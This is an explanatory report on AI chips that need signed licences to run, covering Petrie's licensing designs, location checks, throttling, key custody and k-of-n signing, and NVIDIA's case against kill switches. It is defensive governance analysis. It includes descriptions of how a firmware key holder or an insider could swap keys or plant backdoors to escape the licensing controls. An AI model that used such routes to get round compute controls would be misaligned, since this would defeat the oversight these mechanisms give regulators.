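# Who controls AI chips that need permission to run: legal authority and technical ability to issue, suspend, update and recover

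## How an AI chip can be made to need permission

Hardware compute governance is the use of features built into AI chips to check, limit or stop the work that people do on them. An AI chip is a processor made for training and running large AI models, usually a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA, such as the H100. The largest models need many thousands of these chips, which only a few companies can make. Unlike data or code, which anybody can copy, a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place at a time. For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats chips as a promising place to apply rules.

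Much of the interest in chips that need permission to run comes from export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other destinations. Those rules apply to the sale and don't stop a smuggled H100 from working. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators in cases like this pieced the route together from shipping and payment records, months or years late, with no information from the chips.

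Some researchers have proposed chips that need permission to run. Such a chip works only while it holds a recent authorisation, so whoever grants authorisations can stop it by withholding new ones. This could help counter smuggling, halt the training of a dangerous model in an emergency, or let rival states hold each other to a treaty.

The legal authority to permit a chip to run and the technical ability to do so may belong to different bodies. A law or treaty would authorize a *legal decision-maker* to decide whether a chip may run or under what rules. But the chip can only check a digital signature, not whether the permission is lawful, so practical power lies with the *key holder*, whoever can produce a signature that the chip will accept.

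### Keys, signatures and firmware

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Feeding a message and the private key into a signing algorithm produces a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. The public key cannot produce signatures, and with well-chosen algorithms there is no publicly known practical way to work out the private key from it on today's computers. A chip can therefore store the public key without keeping it secret.

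A valid signature proves that somebody used the private key, but not that this person had a right to use it or did so willingly. A chip therefore cannot distinguish a thief's signature from the rightful holder's.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip, and in many of the proposals it also contains the rules that the chip has to follow. Chip makers can update firmware after sale, but if someone else could install their own firmware, they could change those rules. Makers therefore sign their firmware with a private key, the *firmware key*, and build chips that check for that signature, a check called secure boot. For NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations (the H100 is a Hopper chip), the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a small dedicated processor that starts first, from memory inside the GPU that nobody can rewrite,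 and establishes a "chain of trust" before any other firmware may run.

Secure boot alone does not stop a chip from loading old firmware, because an old version's signature remains valid even if that version has a known flaw or predates the rules. Rollback protection closes this gap with a counter that only rises, and the chip will not load firmware with a version number below the counter. NVIDIA's customers already face a similar restriction. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use the company's secure computing features with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later have no supported way to return to 1.7.1 or earlier.

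A regulator would also want to know which firmware a distant chip is running. The chip can report this through attestation, which is a signed statement of its identity, firmware and state. As the chip starts up, it measures the firmware it loads and records the results. It then signs them with a private key unique to it, and outsiders check the signature. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for this in accelerators that handle valuable models, so that a distant party can confirm that the chip is genuine and running authorised firmware before sending it anything sensitive. That party does not have to trust the computer in which the chip sits.

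### Reporting on a chip and stopping it

Public debate often confuses two kinds of mechanism that use this technology, those that report information about a chip and those that can stop it from running.

Location verification is a reporting mechanism. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip corresponds to at most about 100 kilometres of fibre between the server and the chip. A signed reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 500 kilometres of the landmark. Using several landmarks narrows the area. Delays in real networks make the estimate less precise.

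This method is fairly close to practical use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing its own. The paper puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. A chip cannot respond while it is packed in a crate, so the method shows nothing about its journey from factory to data centre. The method also does not stop a chip from running in the wrong country. The paper is explicit that methods like this detect violations, which people then have to investigate and punish.

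An *off-switch*, by contrast, is any mechanism that can stop a chip from working without its owner's agreement. The best-developed idea is offline licensing, which O'Gara and colleagues break into three parts: a licence that permits a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and an action the chip takes when the licence runs out. Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions already in an Intel chip, is a mild commercial precedent.

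A designer can turn a reporting mechanism into an off-switch by making the chip's ability to run depend on the result. Rajaraman and colleagues' design puts a 5G radio inside the GPU package, next to a circuit that can block computation. A verifier, either a regulator or someone acting for one, sends timed challenges through a local 5G cell. Each time the chip passes, the verifier returns a short signed "lease", and the chip computes only while it holds an unexpired lease. The location check is similar to the one above, but a chip that fails it stops computing when its current lease expires.

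### The licensing design of 2024

Earlier reports, including one from the research organisation RAND, described offline licensing in general terms. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, aimed to specify the simplest version that could work, and one that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold.

A licence in this design is a small file with four parts:

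- a device ID, which names the one chip that may use it;
- a licence ID, a number that goes up with each new licence;
- an allowance, expressed in clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work);
- a signature over all of the above, made with the regulator's private key, the *licence key*.

The firmware contains the matching public key. The chip maker's signature protects that key from tampering, but anyone who holds the firmware signing key could replace the public key. The chip then works as follows.

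1. Secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine and recent enough.
2. The chip looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory, the kind that keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. It compares the device ID with its own, confirms that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, checks that the allowance is a sensible number, and verifies the signature against the regulator's public key.
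4. If no licence passes, the chip puts out an error message requesting one and does no computation.
5. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its ID, adds the allowance to a meter, and then runs normally.
6. The meter counts down as clock cycles go by. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Two of the fields in a licence stop it from being used more widely than the regulator intended. The device ID restricts it to one chip, and the licence ID allows it to be used only once.

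Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz uses 1.7 × 10^9 cycles a second, so the licence would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. NVIDIA lists a base speed of 1,125 megahertz and a boost speed of 1,755 megahertz for the PCIe card version of the H100, so on that card the same licence would last between 6.6 days at boost speed and 10.3 days at base speed.

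Petrie's reason for counting clock cycles is that the aim at this stage is only to turn chips on or off, and cycles are the nearest thing to time in use, which makes for a simple rule. Every AI chip can count cycles, and most have several clocks that the firmware can compare for consistency. The drawback is that the licence limits how long a chip runs but not what it runs, while a regulator presumably cares about AI training.

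In the basic version, an owner who switches a chip off loses whatever was left on its current licence. The record of used licences also needs memory that nobody can reset to an earlier state, and chips may have little of it to spare. Petrie guesses that they have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a hundred bits would cover a hundred weekly licences, or slightly less than two years. To save memory, the regulator could issue larger licences less often. Alternatively, the chip could produce a request containing fresh random data each time it starts, which the regulator would sign and send back. The chip would then need no long record of used licences, because an old answer will not match a new request.

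Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. An acknowledged limit of the design is that firmware by itself offers little protection against people who physically modify the hardware. Petrie hoped that doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive, and that firmware licensing could serve as a stopgap until stronger protection was available.

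### Thousands of small locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the stronger version. The 2024 design has in effect one lock per chip. The 2025 design spreads thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across the silicon. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition or routing packets of data left or right. If a block closes, its operation gives wrong results, which makes the chip's output wrong too.

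Each block runs its own permission check. It generates a random 128-bit number called a *nonce*, which is meant to be used once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that nonce and sends it back. The block verifies the signature and raises its stored allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block lets through, and the block stops when the allowance reaches zero. All allowances start at zero whenever the chip powers on.

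Random nonces replace licence IDs. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new nonce has only about a 1 in 10^25 chance of matching an old one, so the block can operate safely without storing its history.

The 2024 design stored the public key as data in updatable firmware. In the 2025 design, the designer draws the key into the circuit itself, in a type of memory whose contents the factory fixes during manufacture. The chip holds no secret for anyone to extract, and no later mistake or firmware update can change the key. This also means that nobody can replace the key in a finished chip, even for a good reason.

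The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block is about one two-millionth of the chip, and 10,000 blocks come to 400 million transistors, or 0.5%.

The extra circuits have more serious drawbacks. Thousands of them complicate a chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could block legitimate use. The nonces also have to leave the building, which the operator of a data centre with no outside connection may dislike. Petrie puts their volume at around 10 kilobytes, which is consistent with a thousand blocks per chip; ten thousand blocks would need about 160 kilobytes. Deployment would also be slow, because no firmware update can add circuits to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*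 (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread.

### Why there is no "off" message

Neither design includes a command to stop a chip, because the command might not reach it. Petrie points out that an "off" signal can't be reliably sent to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection. The owners a regulator most wants to stop have the most reason to keep their chips in such a place.

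Expiry avoids the problem because the chip stops by default unless the owner gets a new licence, so the regulator doesn't have to reach the chip. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The regulator suspends a chip by not signing its next licence. If an inspection finds that some chips are missing, the regulator issues no more licences for those device IDs. If a frontier model turns out to be very dangerous, the regulator can withhold licences much more widely.

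The drawback is that a suspension doesn't take effect immediately. A chip keeps running until its meter reaches zero, and then uses any valid licences it has stored. The 2024 design would ideally let it store several, to avoid needless interruptions. With Petrie's sample licence and one spare, a suspension could take almost two weeks to stop the chip.

Shorter licences let the authoriser stop a chip sooner, but they also reduce how long law-abiding owners can keep their chips running without it. An owner with hourly licences loses the use of every chip if the authoriser's servers are down for an afternoon. Petrie suggests that licences in the 2025 design should last for days, long enough to restore a broken connection or carry the nonces and licences across by hand. Although the length of a licence is a setting in a file, it probably deserves as much political attention as the question of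 who signs.

Expiry also does less harm than permanent erasure when an honest chip fails a check. Rajaraman and colleagues built on an earlier scheme, PowerCATS, in which a chip that failed a location check erased a key it needed to start up. They set their own timing limit so that about one honest reply in a thousand would arrive too late, then simulated 1,000 checks for each of 20 honest chips. Under permanent erasure, 11 of the 20 would have locked themselves, close to what chance predicts at that error rate. Under expiring leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one round. The radio timings were simulated on an otherwise empty cell, so the exact numbers will not carry over to a working data centre. But any check that occasionally fails honest chips will eventually fail every one of them, so the penalty should be reversible.

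### Slowing a chip by degrees

A chip without permission can be slowed down instead of shut off. In RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, an expired licence reduces the GPU to 1% of its performance. The owner could still run diagnostics or get data off the machine, but the GPU would be far too slow to train a large model.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) sought finer control by looking for parts of a GPU that a controller could restrict to slow AI work in particular. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, and cut its memory resources in steps to as little as an eighth of normal. The best target was the L2 cache, fast memory shared by the whole chip. Shrinking the cache to an eighth slowed the stage where a language model reads its prompt by 80%, but had almost no effect on the stage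 where it writes its answer. Making the cache take eight times longer to respond slowed the writing stage instead, with little effect on the reading stage. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a tenth of a millisecond, and the extra circuitry was negligible.

Unlike the export-control authors, Ma and colleagues worry about an AI system that misbehaves on hardware its owner holds legally, where a full shutdown would also stop every other job on the machine. They leave open who should trigger the slowdown. If an outside authority does, they say, the chip has to verify the trigger cryptographically, which again raises the question of who holds the keys. The delivery problem also returns, because an unwilling owner could block a signed order to slow down. For chips in unfriendly hands, graded slowing would need to depend on an expiring licence, as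 it does in RAND's scheme.

### What today's chips have, and what they lack

Chips already on sale have most of the necessary features. NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre GPUs since the V100, added the ability to revoke firmware over the next two generations, and put a root of trust (the fixed starting point for later checks) on the chip with Hopper. Petrie read NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 as implying that the chip has every security feature the 2024 design strictly needs, but was unsure how much secure memory is free. H100s also have counters for operations, memory traffic and power draw. Ansari considers these a weak basis for enforcement because chipmakers designed them for debugging.

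Attestation has become an ordinary commercial service. NVIDIA now offers owners a free monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, which runs daily integrity checks on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The GPU signs measurements of its own state, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values. The software on the customer's machine is read-only. When NVIDIA announced the project in December 2025, it also said that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

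No AI chip on the market is known to carry the additional parts an off-switch would need: a regulator's public key, code or circuits that check licences, and a halt tied to a meter. Petrie's security blocks exist only as a design, and the 5G leases and cache throttling have run only in simulation. Ansari graded the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and classed off-switches and on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Location checks in software ranked a step higher, as near-term engineering.

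No government yet requires an off-switch in AI chips. The rules that Ansari surveyed consist of compute thresholds, reporting duties and export controls. The US bill that comes closest, the Chip Security Act, would provide for tracking through inspections, company declarations or location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). For now, the signature that an H100 needs to start is the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.

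## How to list who can issue, suspend, update and recover

Most proposals for chips that need permission leave open who would hold the licence key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would tie each AI chip to a renewable licence key "from the manufacturer (or a regulator)". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that "a regulator or counterparty" could sign the licences, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the job to a central authority. Petrie does not name the regulator in the 2024 design and treats the question as out of scope in the 2025 one.

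A chip maker, a domestic regulator and a rival state would presumably use the same licence key very differently, so not naming its holder leaves a large gap. Naming the holder would only partly fill it, because people without the key may also be able to stop a chip or free it from control. A useful list therefore starts with each power and then identifies who has it.

### Four powers and six questions

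The list covers four powers:

- issuing, which means signing a licence;
- suspending, which means stopping or limiting a chip's use, by a signed order or by letting its licence expire;
- updating, which means changing the chip's firmware, along with any rules and keys in it;
- recovering, which means restoring rightful control after someone has compromised a key, a chip design or a key holder.

For each power, the list asks six questions:

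1. Who may lawfully decide to use it?
2. Who can produce the signature that the chip will accept?
3. Who delivers that signature to the chip?
4. Who can block it by doing nothing?
5. Who would notice misuse?
6. Who takes over if the holder fails?

The answer to the first question can be found in a statute or treaty. The second requires finding out which public key the chip stores and who can use the matching private key, and the law may not help with that. The questions about delivery and blocking cover people who hold no key, such as staff at a company that forwards licences. The question about misuse is needed because a chip can't distinguish a thief's signature from a lawful one, so misuse has to be detected outside the chip. "Fails" in the last question covers a company going bankrupt, a new government abolishing an agency, and a holder refusing to act.

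"Nobody" and "not specified" are acceptable answers, and often the most informative ones.

### The table for Petrie's 2024 design

The table below applies the six questions to the 2024 licensing design. The answers come from Petrie's description and from what the design implies.

| | Issue | Suspend | Update | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may lawfully decide? | A regulator, not named | The same regulator | The chip maker; a government's power to compel updates on sold chips is uncertain | Not specified |
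| Who can produce the signature? | The licence key holder; also the firmware key holder, after changing the firmware | No signature needed | The firmware key holder, which is the chip maker | The chip maker, by signing firmware that contains a new regulator's key |
| Who delivers it? | The chip maker's servers, then the chip's owner | Nothing to deliver | The chip maker, then the owner | The chip maker, then the owner |
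| Who can block it by doing nothing? | The regulator, the chip maker or the owner | Nobody, because the chip stops by default | The chip maker or the owner | The chip maker or the owner |
| Who would notice misuse? | The regulator, if chips report the licences they use | The owner, who can't see why no licence came | The regulator, if chips report their firmware and it knows what to expect | The same as for an update |
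| Who takes over? | Not specified | Not specified; with no regulator, every chip stops | Not specified | Not specified |

Suspension needs no signature, so anyone who can block a new licence can also suspend a chip. Everyone in the "block" cell for issuing, including the chip maker, therefore belongs in the suspension column too. Petrie argues that the maker should not decide on licences because refusing a customer is bad publicity, which gives the maker a conflict of interest. The maker still has some practical power in every column.

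The uncertain entry in the update column is for chips that customers already own. Petrie writes that a legal order to install the licensing firmware could be effective "if possible". Failing that, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, could make the update a condition of favourable treatment when the owner next applies to buy chips, or the maker could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners also have to raise the rollback counter when they install the new firmware. The scheme therefore starts on chips already sold only if their owners cooperate. For new chips, the factory can load the firmware and raise the counter before sale.

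The answers about misuse depend on attestation. Petrie suggests that before granting new licences, regulators could demand signed reports showing that a chip has used its old ones, mainly to stop owners from stockpiling. These reports could also expose a stolen licence key. If a chip reports a licence that the regulator has no record of issuing, somebody else must have signed it. But someone running a smuggled chip on forged licences has no reason to submit reports. In this design, the chip maker also keeps the register of device keys that outsiders need to check a report, so a regulator investigating the maker would be relying on the maker's own records.

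It is also much easier to prove that a holder signed something than that it did not. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the signature itself proves that the holder signed, while proving that it did not would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. A clean log from the regulator's signing server shows only that this server did not sign, since another device with a copy of the key could have done so.

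The bottom row of the table is almost empty. That matters because destroying every key that can sign licences would disable the chips permanently, according to Petrie's 2025 paper. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without releasing it. These precautions are sensible, but each backup site may add names to the second row, because anyone who can restore the key can also sign with it.

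### Which key outranks which

In the 2024 design, the maker's firmware key is more powerful than the regulator's licence key, because the regulator's public key is data inside firmware that the maker signs. This is true even though the regulator would use its key constantly and the maker only occasionally. Someone with the firmware key could take control of a chip as follows.

1. Write a version of the firmware that contains their own public key in place of the regulator's.
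2. Give it a version number that the rollback counter will allow, and sign it.
3. Get it onto the chip.
4. Sign licences with their own private key, which the chip now accepts.

Whoever holds the firmware signing key could delete the licence check, so that the chip runs without a licence. The holder of the licence key cannot change the firmware. A simple way to rank keys is to check whether the holder of one can change which others the chip accepts.

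The third step is the main obstacle because the owner normally has to install the new version. A maker acting alone therefore can't easily take control of chips whose owner declines updates. The bigger problem for a regulator is an owner who wants to escape the rules and has help from someone inside the maker. That insider may not need the firmware key. Petrie notes that an employee could introduce a backdoor or create a modified version of the firmware. If nobody noticed the change, the maker might then sign it as usual. The list should therefore include the people whose code gets signed as well as those who guard the key.

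This ranking also limits what several regulators can gain by sharing the power to issue licences. To protect against a leaked licence key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, to sign each licence. In the 2024 design, that rule would be part of the firmware. Even if five governments shared the power to issue, one company could replace all five public keys by signing new firmware.

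Petrie and Aarne address this by sharing control of updates as well. Their paper describes a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would put a separate processor in a protected enclosure with each AI chip. The processor would check the chip's work against rules that authorised parties can change, and it would accept new firmware only if k of n listed parties had signed it.

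They also describe how the licence key holder could gain some power over updates. Each licence could state the lowest firmware version it works with, and a chip running anything older would stop. An owner could then ignore an update only until the current licence expires. The licence key holder still could not write the update, so both key holders would have to cooperate to change the rules. But the licence key holder could use the version requirement to suspend chips, for example by requiring a version that does not exist yet.

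### What a hard-wired key changes

Petrie's 2025 design hard-wires the regulator's public key into the chip because a key written after manufacture would be easier to misconfigure, whether by accident or deliberately. A firmware update cannot replace a hard-wired key, so the firmware key holder loses the power to issue permission to run.

The maker probably keeps the power to suspend. A component has to collect the random numbers from the chip's security blocks and return the licences to them. Petrie suggests an on-chip microcontroller, like the ones already on NVIDIA's chips. The microcontroller does not have to be trusted, because it cannot forge a licence, but it could fail to pass one on. If it runs the maker's firmware, the maker could release a version that discards every incoming licence, and the blocks would use up their allowances and stop.

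On this reading, the chip runs only while both key holders allow it, so either can stop it. A government worried mainly about smuggled chips being unlocked might welcome this arrangement. But an owner worried about being cut off now faces two bodies that could do it, and the law may mention only one of them.

Recovery is harder when the key is hard-wired. If someone steals it, the "recover" column for chips already made will list nobody who can install a new one. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches to limit how many chips a single theft affects.

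Hard-wiring the public key also adds some people at the factory to the list. Whoever prepares the final chip design could substitute a different key and gain a lasting power to issue licences for every chip made from that design. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Petrie also proposes some backup blocks, in case public-key cryptography fails, that would share a secret with the authoriser. The same secret is used to make and check licences, so factory staff who load the secrets could keep copies and make licences for those blocks. The copies would not be enough to unlock a chip that also contains public-key blocks, but a complete list would include those staff.

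### The distributor's power to suspend

Petrie's 2024 paper proposes that owners send their applications to the regulator, which decides and signs. The regulator then passes the signed licences to the chip maker, which distributes them through its existing servers. Petrie favours this arrangement because the maker can't approve a licence by accident and the regulator doesn't have to run much technical infrastructure.

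As distributor, the maker can stop a chip by failing to deliver its licence. The chip then runs out of allowance, just as it would if the regulator had refused to sign. The maker can't alter a licence without breaking the signature, and it can't redirect one to a different chip because the licence contains a device ID.

The distributor sees a device ID on every licence, and a chip maker can probably work out which customer bought that device. The distributor could therefore hold back one customer's licences and deliver everyone else's on time. That customer would see only a missing-licence error, and might spend days finding out whether the cause was a decision by the regulator, a dispute with the maker or a broken server. This could happen without any bad motive, since a court in the distributor's home country could order it to stop serving a particular customer. An ordinary outage would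 have the same effect on all customers.

The remedy is a second way for owners to get licences. Petrie already provides one for chips with no network connection, whose owners could collect their device IDs and apply to the regulator by email or through a web portal. If the regulator also sent licences directly to any owner who asked, the distributor could delay a chip's licence but could not stop the chip for long. The regulator could also post the licences publicly, since each works only once, on one chip, but the postings would reveal how many chips were in use.

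A carrier has more power in the 2025 design because owners can't store licences for use after a restart, so anyone who controls the route can keep a restarted chip off. Petrie's fallbacks for a cut connection, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices, would work equally well against a network operator or a chip maker that had decided to withhold licences.

### The arithmetic of k-of-n signing

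Several proposals would split a power among n holders so that any k of them can use it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) illustrates the idea with a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to take part is safe but inconvenient. The standard solution is to require any three. Shamir also notes that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group, while suitable values of k and n let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action.

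If issuing a licence takes signatures from k of n holders, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves only k − 1 willing signers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the part of the flexHEG proposal that deals with treaties, gives the blocking share as n − k votes, which is one too few. With five holders and three signatures required, two refusals still leave three holders who can issue the licence.

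The number of holders needed to issue a licence (k) and the number needed to block it always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of holders. With five holders the sum is six, so requiring one more signature to issue a licence reduces the number of refusals needed to block it by one. Raising k therefore makes a chip harder to switch on wrongly but easier to switch off wrongly.

The effect on suspension depends on how the chip stops. If it stops when its licence expires, the holders suspend it by refusing to sign a new one, and if it runs until it receives a signed order to stop, they suspend it by signing that order. The table shows both cases for five holders.

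| Signing rule | Signatures to issue a licence | Refusals to suspend by expiry | Signatures to suspend by order | Refusals to block the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Under a 1-of-5 rule with expiring licences, any one holder can keep any chip running, and a chip is suspended only if all five refuse to renew its licence. The flexHEG treaty paper suggests this arrangement for operating licences, with a set of major states as the holders. However, one state that is careless or friendly to a chip's owner can license a chip that the other four want stopped.

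Under a 5-of-5 rule, by contrast, every holder has a veto over every chip, and can use it without giving a reason or simply by not answering the request. Under 3-of-5, three holders can issue and three can block, so two holders who disagree with the rest can do neither. Shamir recommends this pattern, in which n = 2k − 1, for guarding keys in general. With five pieces, the owner can lose two and still use the key, and a thief who gets two learns nothing about it.

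If suspension needs a signed order, a 1-of-5 rule lets any single holder stop a chip, while a 5-of-5 rule lets any single holder prevent that by refusing to sign. A rule such as "all five states must agree" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what they must agree to. Ansari mentions proposals that would require consensus among several jurisdictions before anyone could disable a chip. A designer could achieve that with a 1-of-5 rule for expiring licences or a 5-of-5 rule for stop orders. The two would behave alike while every holder was present but very differently if holders disappeared. With expiring licences, one surviving holder could keep the chips running, and they would all stop if none survived. With stop orders, if a single holder were lost, nobody could ever stop a chip. A signed order also has to reach the chip, so an owner outside the group can block it by keeping the chip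 offline.

Some designs might use both methods, and the one that needs fewer people then sets the real threshold for suspension. Suppose that licences need three signatures out of five and that the chip also obeys a stop order signed by all five. Three key holders can suspend the chip by refusing to renew its licence, so requiring all five signatures on a stop order protects owners less than it seems to.

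All of this is still only a proposal. Ansari found no prototype of shared cryptographic control over training runs, and lists how to handle a signatory who doesn't respond as an open question. That question is central for expiring licences, because failing to respond has the same effect as refusing.

### Where the group's key exists

There are two common ways to build a k-of-n rule, and they put different people on the list.

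In Petrie and Aarne's version, each party has its own private key, and no key exists that could approve an update alone. The device computes a fingerprint of the new firmware and goes through the signatures one by one. It skips signers who are not on its stored list or have already been counted, checks each remaining signature against the signer's public key, and accepts the firmware once it has found k valid signatures.

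Shamir's version splits one private key into n pieces. For a 3-of-n rule, the key becomes the point where a randomly chosen quadratic curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the curve. Three points fix a quadratic, so any three holders can work out the key. Two points fit some quadratic through every possible value of the key, so two holders together learn nothing. (The real scheme does this with whole numbers modulo a large prime.)

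In Shamir's example, a device signs a cheque by combining three pieces into a temporary copy of the full key, which it destroys after signing. Someone who tampered with the device could keep the copy and sign alone from then on, even though the list attributes that power to three people. Newer threshold-signature schemes avoid this problem because the holders produce the signature jointly without ever assembling the key. For a chip that checks only one signature, it therefore matters which method produced the signature and who runs the equipment.

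Holders need not have equal numbers of pieces. Shamir shows that a company could give its president three pieces, each vice-president two and each other executive one. If signing requires three pieces, the president could sign alone. The value n is the total number of pieces, not the number of people who hold them.

### A vote that the chip cannot see

The people who decide whether an AI system may run can be different from those who hold the key that carries out the decision. For example, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by a deployed AI agent should decide, period by period, whether it may run. Supporters and opponents contribute a special currency. For each side, the system adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, which gives more weight to broad support than to large sums. In the paper's example, five supporters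 contribute 4 each and score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent contributes 36 and scores 36. The agent runs if it also meets the paper's safety and minimum-support conditions, even though the supporters contributed only 20 in total.

The result becomes a signed compute licence that names the model, its budget of computing work, the period and the policy. The chip checks the licence but doesn't receive the 100 or the 36. If the person with the signing key ignored the vote and signed anyway, the chip would still run the agent. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that whoever holds the key is the governance authority, and call custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". They mention a regulator, an escrow agent or stakeholder representatives who would sign jointly as possible custodians, but don't choose among them.

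The paper presents a theoretical model and no hardware tests, but its point about custody doesn't need an experiment because it follows from what a chip can check. The model includes one limit on a dishonest custodian, a cap on computing work that the hardware would enforce whatever the licence said. The cap protects the public only if the custodian can't change it, so the table needs a separate column for who can set and update it.

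### Common errors

The most common error is probably to list only the agency named in the law. Suppose Congress gave BIS the power to license AI chips, and BIS hired a company to run the signing servers. BIS would be the legal decision-maker, but the company's administrators would hold the keys. BIS could sue the company or cancel its contract, but chips would keep accepting whatever the company signed until BIS regained control of the servers. An accurate entry would also name the company, the team with access and the country where the servers are located.

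Even that team might not be the right answer, because nobody would sign licences by hand. Petrie's estimates for the 2025 design assume a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The 2024 design, using the sample licence, would need fewer than two a second for a million chips, but even that would require automation. A server would presumably sign for every chip on an approved list. Anyone who could edit that list could then issue and suspend licences without access to the key.

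"The chip maker" is too broad an entry for the same reason. In the 2024 design, one company signs the firmware, runs the servers that distribute licences and keeps the register of device keys. Different teams are likely to do these jobs, possibly in different countries, and some may be contractors. A court order or bribe that affected one team would not necessarily affect the others.

Counting signatures can mislead when the holders aren't independent. Five agencies of one government may all obey the same instruction. If five states rent signing servers from the same cloud company, that company can block all of them at once and may be able to sign for them, depending on how they protect their keys. In the arithmetic, n is therefore the number of holders who could in practice refuse each other.

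Lists also go out of date, and some designs deliberately allow the signers to change. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change who may approve later updates and how many signatures those need. They would also allow smaller changes, such as adjusting a number within a set range, with fewer signatures than a full update. If three of five holders could approve a full update, those three could sign one that removed the other two. The removed holders would still have their private keys, but the chips would no longer accept their signatures. The table therefore needs a date and a separate entry for who can change the list of signers.

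## The case against any remote off-switch

Some critics object to anyone issuing or suspending a chip's permission to run, because they think no government or company, however well it guards the keys, should be able to stop a chip against its owner's wishes. Chip companies argue this most loudly, since they would have to build the mechanism and sell chips that contain it. In the 1990s, some cryptographers and civil-liberties groups reached a similar view about a chip for encrypting phone calls.

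### NVIDIA's statement

The best-known version of the argument is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published on 5 August 2025. Reber denied that NVIDIA's chips contain kill switches and said that they never should. Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about suspected backdoors, as Brodkin reported in *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* (2025). U.S. Representative Bill Foster was also leading a bipartisan bill to track AI chips and keep diverted ones from booting, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*.

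Reber's main argument is that a built-in off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", who could use it to disable machines that people depend on, such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars that use NVIDIA's GPUs. Good security practice layers several safeguards so that no single failure can shut a system down, and an off-switch would add a single point of failure. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to remove the danger. Reber writes that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, and that an off-switch would be a vulnerability they had created on purpose.

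Reber also rejects the comparison between an off-switch and a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on and controls it afterwards. NVIDIA is willing to offer monitoring and patching software on those terms, with the customer's knowledge and consent. Reber compares buying a chip with a hard-wired switch to buying a car from a dealership that keeps "a remote control for the parking brake".

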